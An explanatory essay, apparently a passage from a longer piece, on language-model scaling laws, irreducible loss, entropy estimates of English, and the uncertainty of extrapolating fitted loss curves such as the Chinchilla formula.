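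If compute grows by a constant factor each year, a power law in compute becomes an exponential decline in calendar time. With fivefold annual growth, GPT-3's fitted curve implies that loss is multiplied by 5^−0.048 each year, a 7.4% decline. Progress is therefore proportionally steady over time, even though each additional dollar reduces loss by less. Both descriptions are accurate, and much of the disagreement over whether scaling is impressive comes from measuring the same gains per year or per dollar.

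The reply depends on the growth continuing, however. The table applies GPT-3's line, with no floor, to three rates of growth:

| What grows | Growth per year | Fall in loss per year | Years to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, at the rate since 2020 | 5× | 7.4% | 9 |
| Chip performance per dollar only, with flat budgets | 1.49× | 1.9% | 36 |
| Hardware and algorithms, with flat budgets | 4.2× | 6.7% | 10 |

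The last row comes from *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on the forum LessWrong. It assumes that each year, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third and hardware improves 1.4-fold. Together, these gains are equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute about every 1.6 years. Capabilities could then keep growing quickly even if AI investment levelled off as a share of the economy.

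Ord discounted better algorithms because they lower the constant in front of the curve without changing its steepness, but this seems too dismissive. On a power law, cutting the compute needed to a third has the same effect as tripling the compute, and researchers have been making cuts of that size every year. A more serious worry is that algorithms may improve more slowly once compute stops growing, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* lists fewer and smaller experiments among the main expected drawbacks of a slowdown. The ten-year figure in the last row is therefore probably optimistic.

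### How long the multiplying can last

In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argued that exponential growth in compute, investment and energy could continue until 2030. More recent figures show that the growth in compute is getting harder to sustain. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they must double their share of new chips each year or run for longer.

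The leading companies still have some room to do this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. It gives an illustration in which two companies with a combined 20% share quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Within five years they hold about 80% of the total, and after that they can grow only as fast as the chip supply does.

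AI and cloud companies are spending as if they plan to keep scaling. Anthropic's bill for computing and the facilities behind it came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies' capital spending will be $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027.

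A trillion dollars is almost 1% of the world's yearly output. Once the leading companies can no longer take a larger share, continuing to quadruple compute each year would require capital spending to more than double annually, even with better chips. Spending that doubled yearly from 1% would exceed today's entire world output in under seven years, so growth has to slow well before then unless AI greatly speeds up the economy. Epoch AI reaches the same conclusion about compute growth but doesn't expect a sudden stop, since companies with flat budgets would keep adding chips and training new models.

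Construction times may slow scaling earlier. A company that needs $30 million of chips can rent them almost at once. One that needs $3 billion of compute has to build a data centre, which takes a year or two, and one that needs $300 billion may need a new chip factory, which takes four or five. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase adds about a year between planning a project and using it. That would delay a trillion-dollar cluster at OpenAI from about 2030 to about 2035. The estimate assumes that investors wait to see what each stage earns before paying for the next.

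Growth in compute can continue for longer if the compute pays for itself. OpenAI has published graphs in which its compute and revenue both roughly triple every year, and presents this as a cycle in which better models bring in the money for more compute. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord points out that this would make revenue proportional to compute, with an exponent of about 1, whereas the exponent for loss is about 0.05. He suspects that revenue mostly determines how much compute the company can buy, rather than the reverse, and doubts that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought in ten times the revenue.

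## The irreducible loss

Even if compute could keep multiplying, the loss could not follow GPT-3's line forever. A pure power law gets arbitrarily close to zero, but the loss on real text can't, because a writer who has written "The kettle began to" might continue in several ways, and no model can know which. Kaplan and colleagues said in January 2020 that their trends would have to level off for this reason, but they did not know how high the floor was or how much it would matter once models got near it.

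### Entropy and divergence

Suppose that half of the writers who get that far continue with "whistle", a quarter with "boil" and a quarter with "steam". A model that assigned these probabilities would have a loss of 0.69 nats when the next word was "whistle" and 1.39 nats otherwise. Its average loss would be 1.04 nats, and no other choice of probabilities gives a lower average. This minimum is the entropy of the next word.

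A model that gives "steam" 50% and the other two words 25% each has an average loss of 1.21 nats. The extra 0.17 nats is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the text and the model, which is the loss added by the model's wrong probabilities.

Any loss splits in the same way. Let p be the true probability of each possible next token and q the probability that the model gives it. Then the average loss is

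−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

The first term on the right is the entropy. It doesn't contain q, so changing the model can't affect it. The second is the divergence, which is zero if the model has every probability right and positive otherwise. The divergence equals −Σ p ln(q/p). Since ln x is never more than x − 1, Σ p ln(q/p) is at most Σ (q − p), which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The divergence therefore can't be negative.

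Averaged over all passages of text, the entropy is the irreducible loss and the divergence is the reducible loss. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) gives the reducible part a more concrete meaning. If a model is well calibrated, so that the tokens it rates at 70% come next 70% of the time, its reducible loss is the information about the next token that the earlier text contains and the model fails to use. A model can be perfectly calibrated and still miss nearly all of this information, for example by ignoring the earlier text and giving every token its overall frequency in the language.

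A pure power law has to fail somewhere, and where it fails depends greatly on the height of the floor. GPT-3's line, L = 2.57 × C^−0.048, would reach a floor of 1 nat at 347 million PF-days, but a floor of 1.7 nats at about 5,500 PF-days, only one and a half times what GPT-3's training used.

### A power law with a constant

In October 2020, Henighan and colleagues fitted a formula that allows for the floor:

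L = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

Here x is compute, model size or amount of data, L∞ is the irreducible loss, and L∞, x₀ and α are all fitted parameters. On a log-log plot, this saturating power law is nearly straight while the loss is far above L∞, then bends towards the horizontal. L∞ equals the entropy of the data only if a large enough Transformer with unlimited data can reproduce the true probabilities exactly, which Henighan and colleagues stated as an assumption.

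The formula worked well for images. The models generated them one colour value at a time. For photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, the estimated irreducible loss was 602 nats per image from the compute trend and 599 from the data trend. On this very simple kind of data, models with about a billion parameters came within a few nats of those estimates.

A fitted constant can also be higher than the entropy. Henighan and colleagues trained models on school-style mathematics problems, where the entropy is zero because the question fully determines the answer. When they tested the models on harder problems than those in training, the fits still had constants of 0.14 nats for compute and 0.28 for model size. Those constants reflect what models trained in that way would fail to learn at any scale. A constant fitted to language data could also include some loss from this kind of failure.

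They fitted no constant for language. They took their language results from the GPT-3 paper and wrote that even the largest models did not yet give a "meaningful estimate for the entropy of natural language". They left the constant out because they could not measure the irreducible loss, and they never suggested that language had none.

### Two curves for the same data

A made-up rival to GPT-3's line shows why they couldn't. The rival has a floor of 1 nat and nearly twice the exponent:

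L = 1.0 + 1.57 × C^−0.09

| Compute (PF-days) | Pure power law (nats) | With a floor of 1 nat (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.58 | 3.92 |
| 1 | 2.57 | 2.57 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 100 | 2.06 | 2.04 |
| 1,000 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.32 | 1.45 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.95 | 1.24 |

Between 1 and 1,000 PF-days, the pure power law and the curve with a floor are never more than 0.03 nats apart, and usually closer to 0.02, which is the variation Kaplan and colleagues found between random seeds. At GPT-3's 3,640 PF-days the gap is still under 0.02, so nobody could have told from GPT-3's loss which curve it was on. At a million PF-days the curves are 0.13 nats apart, and by a billion the pure power law is below the other curve's floor.

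Curves with such different exponents can agree so well because the slope of a saturating curve on a log-log plot is its exponent multiplied by the reducible share of the loss at that point. In the example, that share falls from 61% at 1 PF-day to 46% at 1,000, so the slope falls from 0.055 to 0.041. A straight line with a slope of 0.048, midway between those values, stays close to the curve.

The curves do separate at the low-compute end, where they differ by 0.34 nats at a thousandth of a PF-day, far more than random variation. Kaplan and colleagues had plenty of runs that small, which in principle could have ruled out this particular rival. But details of the training set-up affect the loss most in very small runs, and later work found that some of those details had been wrong.

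### The bend, measured

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues repeated the 2020 experiments at a similar scale. In more than 900 runs, they trained models of 5 million to 901 million parameters on two collections of web text. In the last round of experiments, they tuned the learning rate, batch size and another optimizer setting to each model's size. The lowest loss for each amount of compute then followed a slightly curved line on the log-log plot. A saturating power law fitted it well, with an exponent of about 0.1, twice the 2020 figure.

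They also tested the curve on a run larger than those used to fit it. They trained their largest model with 8 × 10^19 operations, just under 1 PF-day, and its loss of 2.943 nats lay on the predicted trend. The same kind of formula extrapolated poorly in their experiments with untuned settings.

Kaplan and colleagues saw a straight line partly because their compute count left out the model's last layer, which turns its internal numbers into a probability for each token. In the models of Porian and colleagues, this omission understates compute by about 10% for the largest model and about 90% for the smallest. A saturating curve is steepest at low compute. Undercounting there moves the points to the left and makes that end shallower, so the whole curve looks straighter.

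A shorter warm-up (the opening phase of training, when the learning rate rises from zero) and better tuning each lowered the loss by up to half a nat at the smallest budgets and by very little at the largest. Half a nat is more than the 0.34-nat gap between the two example curves at a thousandth of a PF-day. Porian and colleagues also had less random variation in their results. On their main text collection, the losses of the better models varied by only about 0.002 nats between seeds, so a bend of a few hundredths of a nat was easy to see.

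This is good evidence for a bend and much weaker evidence for where the curve ends up. Every run used less than 1 PF-day, and training GPT-3 took nearly 4,000 times as much compute as the largest run. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) also found signs of the same shape, in models of up to 16 billion parameters. Straight lines fitted to the low, middle and high parts of its compute range had different slopes.

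*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) offers a subtler check. Qiu and colleagues trained models of several sizes on small generated images, fitted a floor to the final losses, and subtracted it from the loss throughout each run. After rescaling, the training curves of all the models lay almost exactly on top of one another. Subtracting a very different number spoiled the match. They got similar matches with chess games, but did not test ordinary prose. The match is a reason to treat the floor as a real feature of how these models learn, because there is no reason to expect a constant that merely improved the fit to the final losses to line up the rest of the curves too.

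The larger exponent favors scaling. Halving the reducible loss takes about a thousand times as much compute, compared with a million times as much for halving the whole loss on the 2020 line. A saturating curve also has less loss to remove, because it levels off above zero.

### How much of the loss is floor

Hoffmann and colleagues published the best-known estimate of the floor for language. They fitted the losses of more than 400 runs with a formula that has separate terms for the model's size N and the number of training tokens D:

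L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The constant E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the loss from its limited training. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tests its results with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The paper's formula predicts a loss of 1.94 nats for Chinchilla. The irreducible loss is 87% of that, so a larger model trained on more data could remove at most the remaining 0.25 nats. About two thirds of this remainder comes from the data term.

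Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from a published graph and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their estimate of the floor is 1.82 nats, with a standard error of 0.03. Under their fit, Chinchilla's loss is 1.97 nats, of which 92% is the floor and 0.16 nats is reducible. Raising the floor by 0.13 nats, or 8%, therefore removes more than a third of the reducible loss.

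These fits imply a much flatter curve than GPT-3's. Suppose a developer uses ten times Chinchilla's compute and increases model size and data in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues advise. The loss falls by 0.05 nats (2.7%) under the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, and by 0.07 nats (3.7%) under the original constants. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 10.5% on GPT-3's line. If the fits are even roughly right, the total loss was already flattening towards its floor at Chinchilla's scale, and returns were diminishing in that sense.

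The refitted floor of 1.82 nats applies only to Chinchilla's text and tokenizer. GPT-3 used different ones, so its loss of 1.73 nats can be below that floor without contradiction. For the same reason, comparing the two figures doesn't show how close GPT-3 was to its own floor.

### Guessing games and other estimates

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the entropy of English in 1951 with a guessing game. A person read part of a passage and kept guessing the next letter until they got it right. From the number of guesses each letter took, Shannon concluded that English with long context has between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of entropy per character. At 4.3 characters per token, the average in the 2020 text, that is 2.6 to 5.6 bits per token, or 1.79 to 3.87 nats.

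The guess counts contain all the information in the text. Someone who would make the same guesses in the same order could rebuild the passage from the counts by guessing along and stopping at the recorded number each time. The entropy of the counts therefore can't be lower than the entropy of the text. It can easily be higher, because a person who misses a pattern needs more guesses and makes the text look less predictable than it is. The calculation behind Shannon's lower limit of 0.6 assumes a guesser who always tries the letters in the best possible order, so only the upper limit is safe for real people.

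In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) had four open models play Shannon's game, using probabilities instead of guesses. A language model's average loss is also an upper bound on the entropy, however good the model. Measuring it can therefore show that the entropy is lower than people thought, as GPT-3's 1.73 nats did for Shannon's range if the conversion is fair. Estimating how much lower requires extrapolating a curve.

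Scheibner and colleagues also found that the floor depends on how much preceding text the model can read. Shannon thought that predictability stopped improving after about 100 letters. On web pages, their models' predictions were still improving slowly when the context reached around 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau. On poems, the loss did seem to level off, at a much higher value. The web page results are compatible with an old conjecture that the entropy per character shrinks towards zero as texts get longer, although the decline is far slower than earlier data had suggested.

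The irreducible loss depends on how much context the model has. Kaplan and colleagues averaged the loss over passages of 1,024 tokens, so many of their predictions used only a few hundred tokens of context. A model that could read the rest of the document would have a lower irreducible loss on the same words.

*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) extrapolates the loss of several open models to unlimited context, with the models themselves unchanged. Comparing these limits per token can be misleading because the models use different tokenizers. On the same web text, the limit is 2.70 nats per token for DCLM and 2.40 for OLMo, but in bits per character the two are nearly equal, at 0.71 and 0.72.

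Ravanbakhsh and colleagues have one of the latest estimates. They measured dozens of open models on web pages collected in August 2026, chosen to reduce the chance that the models had trained on them, and fitted a floor of 0.317 nats per byte. This is roughly 0.46 bits per character, since a byte is about one character of English. Their range is 0.38 to 0.48 bits, and they call the uncertainty about the floor the most important limitation of their results.

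The table gives these estimates in bits per character. The 2020, 2022 and 2024 rows are converted at 4.3 characters per token, which is only a guess for Chinchilla's text. The 2020 row is a conjecture by Kaplan and colleagues, who suggested 1.7 nats per token because two of their scaling laws conflict at that loss.

| Text | Method | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Printed English, 1951 | People guessing letters | 0.6 to 1.3 |
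| Pages linked from Reddit, 2020 | Conflict between two scaling laws | 0.57 |
| Chinchilla's training text, 2022 | Scaling law with a constant | 0.57 |
| The same, 2024 | Corrected fit | 0.61 |
| Web pages, 2026 | Existing models, unlimited context | 0.71 to 0.84 |
| Poetry, 2026 | Existing models, unlimited context | 1.20 |
| Web pages from August 2026 | Scaling law with a constant | 0.46 |

Averaging these figures would be a mistake. Shannon's alphabet had 27 symbols, with no capitals or punctuation, and web pages contain menus and stock phrases that are easier to predict than a poem. The figures in the two rows for existing models are higher partly because they include the loss from what those models have failed to learn.

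Even so, the estimates of the irreducible loss make a pure power law unlikely. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took nearly 6 million PF-days of compute. At that scale, GPT-3's trend line gives a loss of 1.22 nats per token, or 0.41 bits per character. Only the bottom of the latest range for the irreducible loss is lower than that.

### What a small reducible loss is worth

Even when nine tenths of a model's loss is irreducible, the model may still have much to learn from text, and more scale may still help. Kaplan and colleagues illustrated this by imagining a string of random tokens added to every passage in the dataset. No model can predict these tokens, so they raise every model's loss by the same amount without changing what a model can learn from the real text.

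Suppose a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss on real text from 2.06 to 1.84 nats, a fall of 11%. If one token in ten is then made random, the loss on each random token is 10.8 nats, the same as for a model that has learned nothing. The average loss now falls from 2.94 to 2.74, or only 7%, and the curve on the log-log plot is flatter, although the larger model has made exactly the same progress with the real text.

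The argument is sound, and it makes the 87% and 92% for Chinchilla much less alarming, because those figures depend on how much unpredictable material the text contains. The distance to the floor matters more, and Kaplan and colleagues suggested that even a small reduction in that distance might bring a large improvement in quality. But enthusiasts who accept this argument must also accept that the straightness of the 2020 line was never a direct measure of learning, since random tokens can bend a line without changing what models learn.

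The thought experiment also can't show that the last few hundredths of a nat contain anything useful. Better evidence comes from the 32-by-32-pixel image generators that Henighan and colleagues adapted to classify photographs from a shrunken version of ImageNet, a standard labelled collection. The researchers replaced each model's output layer with a simple classifier and trained the whole network a little further.

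By Henighan and colleagues' formula, about 91% of the generative loss of a model with 10 million parameters is already irreducible, and making the model ten times larger lowers the total loss by only about 2%. Yet at these sizes, the generatively trained models' classification loss and error rate kept falling along a straight line on a log-log plot. Size alone doesn't explain this, because when Henighan and colleagues trained the same networks on classification from scratch, the large ones overfitted, learning the training pictures too closely and doing worse on new ones. Generative training gave the large models a big advantage but made almost no difference to the small ones.

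Much of what the models needed for classification may therefore have come with the last reductions in generative loss. Henighan and colleagues also suggested a more mundane explanation, that generative training may simply have kept the large networks from overfitting. Either way, a flat generative loss curve was a poor guide to how useful the models were.

Something similar could easily happen with text. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the result of a multiplication, and the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 5% to 95%. The model has more or less learned to multiply, and its average loss has fallen by 0.0003 nats. Chinchilla's reducible loss, at 0.16 to 0.25 nats, is large enough for more than 500 improvements of that size. It is also large enough to include many obscure dates and football scores, and a nat saved on those lowers the loss as much as a nat saved on arithmetic.

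## How far a fitted curve can be extrapolated

The estimates of the floor and any forecast of a larger model's loss all come from extending a formula past the runs used to fit it. A formula that passes close to every measured point is good evidence about models between the smallest and largest measured. Its forecasts for larger models depend on whether it has the right shape, and a close fit is much weaker evidence of that.

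### What a close fit leaves open

Suppose first that the shape is right: the loss really does follow a straight line on a log-log plot, and the only error is random variation between runs. With n runs spread evenly over W orders of magnitude, the uncertainty of the line's forecast is

standard error = (s/√n) × √(1 + 12d²/W²)

where s is the scatter of single runs around the line and d is the distance, in orders of magnitude, from the middle of the range. The 2020 compute law covered eight orders of magnitude and GPT-3 lay about two beyond them, so W is 8 and d is 6. If there had been a hundred runs, each scattering by 1%, the forecast for GPT-3 would have had a standard error of about 0.3%. Two orders of magnitude further out, it would still be under 0.4%.

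Random error therefore grows slowly, and by itself would allow a very long extrapolation. But the calculation assumes that the line stays straight, so it would give the same 0.3% even if the loss leveled off just past the largest run.

Fitting a curve over a wide range of compute helps less than it seems to, partly because most of the runs use little compute. A lab that divides its compute equally among orders of magnitude can do only a tenth as many runs at each step up. Delphi, an open set of language-model training runs, has 81 runs at up to 3.6 × 10^20 operations and seven larger ones spread over the next two and a half orders of magnitude. The small runs strongly influence the slope of the fitted line, but they are also the most affected by details such as warm-up length.

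Some influences also have almost no visible effect until a model is large. A floor is one example, since the two curves in the previous section stayed within 0.03 nats of each other over three orders of magnitude. A shortage of text is another, because a run on 23 billion tokens goes equally well whether one trillion or a thousand trillion usable tokens exist. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their lines, and they estimated where the trends would fail by comparing two of the laws with each other.

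Logarithmic axes make departures from a line hard to see. Take a graph ten centimetres tall whose vertical axis covers half an order of magnitude, like the 2020 plots. The table shows how far above GPT-3's line a point would sit, and how much more compute it would take to bring the loss back down to the line's value:

| Loss above the line | Height on the graph | Compute needed to make it up |
|---|---|---|
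| 1% | 0.9 mm | 1.2 times |
| 2% | 1.7 mm | 1.5 times |
| 5% | 4.2 mm | 2.8 times |
| 10% | 8.3 mm | 7.3 times |

A 1% departure from the fitted curve is about as tall as a plotted dot. A 5% departure is still easy to miss on a graph that spans eight orders of magnitude, but it nearly triples the compute needed to reach a given loss.

The effect of an error in the exponent grows with the distance extrapolated. The 2020 exponents of 0.050 and 0.048 differ by only 0.002, and two power laws with these exponents that agree at one point differ by 0.9% after two orders of magnitude and 4.7% after ten. Besiroglu and colleagues found a worse case in the published Chinchilla formula, where Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the exponent for training tokens from 0.2849 to 0.28. At 100 billion tokens, an ordinary amount in those experiments, the rounding raises the data term by 13%, or 0.04 nats. The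 effect is this large because the constant in front is the term's value at a single token, so changing only the exponent keeps the curve fixed at that point, eleven orders of magnitude away from the data.

### The Chinchilla intervals

Undoing the rounding removed most of the mismatch between the published formula and the runs, but Besiroglu and colleagues found a second problem. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the best model size grows as a power of compute, with exponent β/(α + β), and they gave a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for this exponent.

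Besiroglu and colleagues checked the published interval by bootstrapping. They drew 240 runs at random from the 240 they had recovered, allowing repeats, and refitted the formula. They did this 4,000 times to see how much the answer varied. Their 80% interval was about 0.05 wide, roughly fifty times the published width. An interval narrows with the square root of the number of runs, so matching the published width would take 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500.

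A fitting program adjusts the constants step by step and stops when the improvements become very small. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped too early. The same thing happened on the bootstrap samples. The constants hardly moved from their starting values, so the refits agreed with one another almost perfectly. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed this explanation.

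The two sets of constants also show that formulas can agree within the fitted range and still differ beyond it. For a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, both formulas give a loss of 2.44 nats. With 10 trillion tokens, twenty times the most used in any fitted run, the original constants give 1.94 and the corrected ones 2.01. That difference of 0.07 nats is at least as large as the reduction in loss either formula predicts from a tenfold increase in compute at Chinchilla's scale.

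The correction was still open to doubt, because Besiroglu and colleagues had read each loss from the colour of a dot on a 256-shade scale, which limited their precision to about 0.01 nats. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, removed most of that doubt by using a figure that plots the loss as a position and decoding 115 runs from the drawing instructions in the file. Their interval was 0.045 wide, against the published 0.001. They also reproduced the narrow interval by starting every refit from the finished fit, a common shortcut.

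The main conclusion of Hoffmann and colleagues held up, since both reanalyses put the exponent near 0.5, the value at which model size and training data grow in equal proportion. The stated precision was wrong, but a reader of the 2022 paper could not have seen that from a plot of the curve.

### Different curves through the same runs

Even a fitting program that works properly returns one set of constants, and very different sets may fit the same runs about equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much it matters for scaling laws, using four sets of language-model runs:

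| Source | Runs | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 123 | 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 |
| Meta's Llama 3 | 133 | 6 × 10^18 to 1 × 10^22 |
| Delphi | 81 | 3 × 10^18 to 4 × 10^20 |
| Apple's models | 149 | 1 × 10^18 to 4 × 10^22 |

They fitted the Chinchilla formula, which has five constants, to each set of runs by the standard method, starting the fitting program from 3,125 points and keeping the best fit. They then searched for other constants that fitted the runs at least as well, and kept the two curves with the highest and lowest predicted loss at 300 times the largest run's compute. The compute needed to reach a target loss differed between these two curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set of runs.

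Those factors correspond to small differences in loss because the curves are so flat. On the corrected Chinchilla constants, 14 times Chinchilla's compute lowers the loss by only about 0.06 nats, or 3%, and 146 times lowers it by about 0.09, or 5%. A forecast can therefore be within a few percent on a given model's loss but off by a factor of 100 on the compute needed to reach a given loss. Predicting when models will reach some level requires the compute forecast. If compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 14 is a difference of 1.6 years and a factor of 146 is 3.1 years.

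Some of the spread comes from poor fitting rather than from the runs. Mlodozeniec and Frei wrote a slower program that divides the possible constants into boxes, works out the smallest error that any constants in a box could give, and discards the boxes that cannot contain the best fit. They used it to show that the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the true minimum. Using more starting points usually narrowed the spread, but on the Llama 3 runs, 32 starting points gave a better fit than 3,125.

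The researchers could not measure how much ambiguity remains when the five-constant formula fits almost perfectly, because the computation was too demanding to run. They did run it for a simpler three-constant formula, using ten artificial data points. Two curves whose errors were both within 1% of the minimum differed 75-fold in the compute needed for a given loss. But the researchers had designed the points to be ambiguous by generating them from a curve that changes slope partway, which neither fitted curve could match. The example proves that such cases exist, but the four real sets of runs are better evidence of how common they are.

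A pure power law has only two constants and would give a much narrower spread of predictions from the same runs. That would be no reason to trust it more, since the spread is narrow only because the formula assumes the loss has no floor above zero.

### Curves that change slope

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for curves that follow one power law for a while and then another. With a single change of slope, or break, it is

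L = E + b·x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here x is compute, data or model size, and E is the limit that L approaches as x grows. The constant d is the scale at which the break happens, and f sets how gradual the break is. When x is far below d, the bracket is close to 1 and the exponent is c₀. When x is far above d, the 1 in the bracket no longer matters, the whole factor becomes (x/d)^(−c₁), and the exponent is c₀ + c₁. A negative c₁ makes the curve shallower. Each additional break adds another bracketed factor.

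Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that this formula can fit any smooth curve if it has enough breaks, so they tested it on larger scales than those used for fitting. It forecast better than four simpler formulas on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks. In nearly all of these tests, though, the fit already included points from around a break, so they mostly measured whether the formula can follow a curve after the break has begun.

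Their results for plain language-modelling loss bear more directly on the 2020 line. They extrapolated the loss of five language models to larger amounts of training text. A pure power law was typically off by 0.6% to 1.7%, and a power law with a constant by 0.03% to 0.17%. The broken law did about as well as the power law with a constant and was the best of all the formulas for three of the five models. In these runs, adding the constant, which sets a floor on the loss, improved forecasts much more than adding breaks did.

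Could anyone see a break coming? Suppose that GPT-3's line, with its exponent of 0.048, were to bend to half that slope at some scale. The table gives the resulting loss as a percentage above the old line, for a gradual break (f = 1) and a sharper one (f = 0.25):

| Compute relative to the break | Gradual break | Sharper break |
|---|---|---|
| A hundredth | 0.02% | practically 0 |
| A tenth | 0.23% | 0.00006% |
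| At the break | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| 10 times | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| 100 times | 12% | 12% |

A lab whose largest run was a tenth of the way to the gradual break would have to detect a loss about 0.004 nats above the old line. If losses varied by 0.02 nats between random seeds, as in the 2020 experiments, the lab would need about a hundred runs of that size to be reasonably sure. If they varied by 0.002 nats, as they did for Porian and colleagues, a few runs might be enough, as long as the lab also knew the old line that precisely. No realistic number of runs of that size would reveal the sharper break.

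Caballero and colleagues encountered this limit with a small Transformer that learned to add four-digit numbers. Its performance curve changed slope at about 415 training examples. Although they averaged more than a thousand runs at each dataset size, they could forecast the rest of the curve only after including runs with at least 720 examples, well past the break. Caballero later wrote in a forum comment that a very large number of runs makes it possible to predict a sufficiently gradual break in advance, but not a sharp one.

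Breaks are even harder to predict when several quantities vary at once. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extend the formula to model size, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate, and allow the position of a break in one of them to depend on the others. If so, a lab that found no break at a given model size with one amount of data could still find one at that size with a different amount. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) criticizes the usual practice of reporting a single best curve and proposes a Bayesian method that assigns probabilities to different continuations.

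### Rare patterns as an explanation

If the data cannot settle what happens past the largest run, a theory might do so by explaining where the power law comes from and what would end it. Kaplan and colleagues had no such theory. Many later explanations start from the fact that a few things in language are very common and most are rare.

Suppose that text contains a long list of separate patterns, such as spelling rules, idioms and dates, ranked from the most to the least common. The pattern at rank k has a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a), where a is greater than zero. A model learns the n commonest patterns and none of the rest, and each unlearned pattern adds to the loss in proportion to its frequency. The reducible loss is then proportional to

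Σ k^−(1+a) over all k > n ≈ ∫ k^−(1+a) dk from n to ∞ = n^−a / a

which is a power law in n with exponent a.

The sum is easier to picture if the patterns are split into groups that each cover a tenfold range of ranks. If a is 0.35, close to the exponent for model size in both Chinchilla fits, a pattern at ten times the rank is 10^1.35, or about 22, times rarer. The group between ranks 1,000 and 10,000 has ten times as many patterns as the group between 100 and 1,000, but each is about 22 times rarer, so the group contributes about 45% as much to the loss. The next group contributes 45% of that, and so on. Learning ten times as many patterns therefore leaves about 45% of the reducible loss, however many the model has already learned.

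Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) turn this picture into theorems in *Effective Frontiers*. They assume that the patterns are independent, that models learn more common ones first, that the boundary between learned and unlearned patterns is sharp, and that the number of patterns a model can hold grows as a power of its size. For data, they reason that a model cannot learn a pattern that never occurs in its training text. A pattern with frequency p is likely to occur once there are more than about 1/p samples, so D samples cover patterns down to a rank of about D^(1/(1+a)), and the reducible loss falls as D^(−a/(1+a)). The exponent is the same if a model must see a pattern ten or a hundred times to learn it.

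The Chinchilla measurements allow a rough check of the theory. If the number of patterns learned is proportional to model size, a model-size exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, fairly close to the 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues measured. But the corrected data exponent is 0.37, which is larger than the corrected model-size exponent, and this simple version of the theory can't produce a data exponent larger than the model-size exponent. If the number of patterns instead grows only as the 0.6th power of model size, setting a to 0.58 gives both corrected exponents. Because the theory can be adjusted to match either fit, a match is not strong evidence for it.

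It does give definite conditions under which the power law would stop:

- The list of patterns may end. If it ends at rank K, the reducible loss is proportional to n^−a − K^−a, and it falls to zero faster than a power law as the model nears the end.
- The frequencies may follow a different power law beyond some rank. The loss curve would then have a break.
- The training text may run out. Patterns too rare to occur in it are out of reach for a model of any size, and the loss levels off above the true floor.
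- Some common patterns may be hard to learn. Long multiplication is a plausible example, and a model that skips it is no longer learning in order of frequency.

None of these has to show up in the measured curve beforehand. A larger model has a lower loss than a smaller one only because it has learned patterns that the smaller one has not. The patterns that no model has learned yet add the same amount to every measured loss, as the irreducible loss does. A perfectly straight line up to the largest run is therefore compatible with almost any frequencies further down the list, and those frequencies determine the next model's loss.

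### Measuring the text itself

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) partly gets around this problem by deriving the exponent from two measurements of the text. The theory covers the case where data is the only limit.

The first is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as a reader sees more of the preceding text. With n earlier tokens, the gap between the remaining uncertainty and its limit shrinks as n^−g. The second is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens as the distance n between them grows. This decline is modeled as n^−h.

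A model has to detect such links against random noise in its training text, and with D tokens the noise is proportional to D^−1/2. A link across n tokens becomes detectable once n^−h is larger than the noise, so the model can use context up to a length of about D^(1/(2h)). Putting that length into the first relation gives

reducible loss ∝ D^(−g/(2h))

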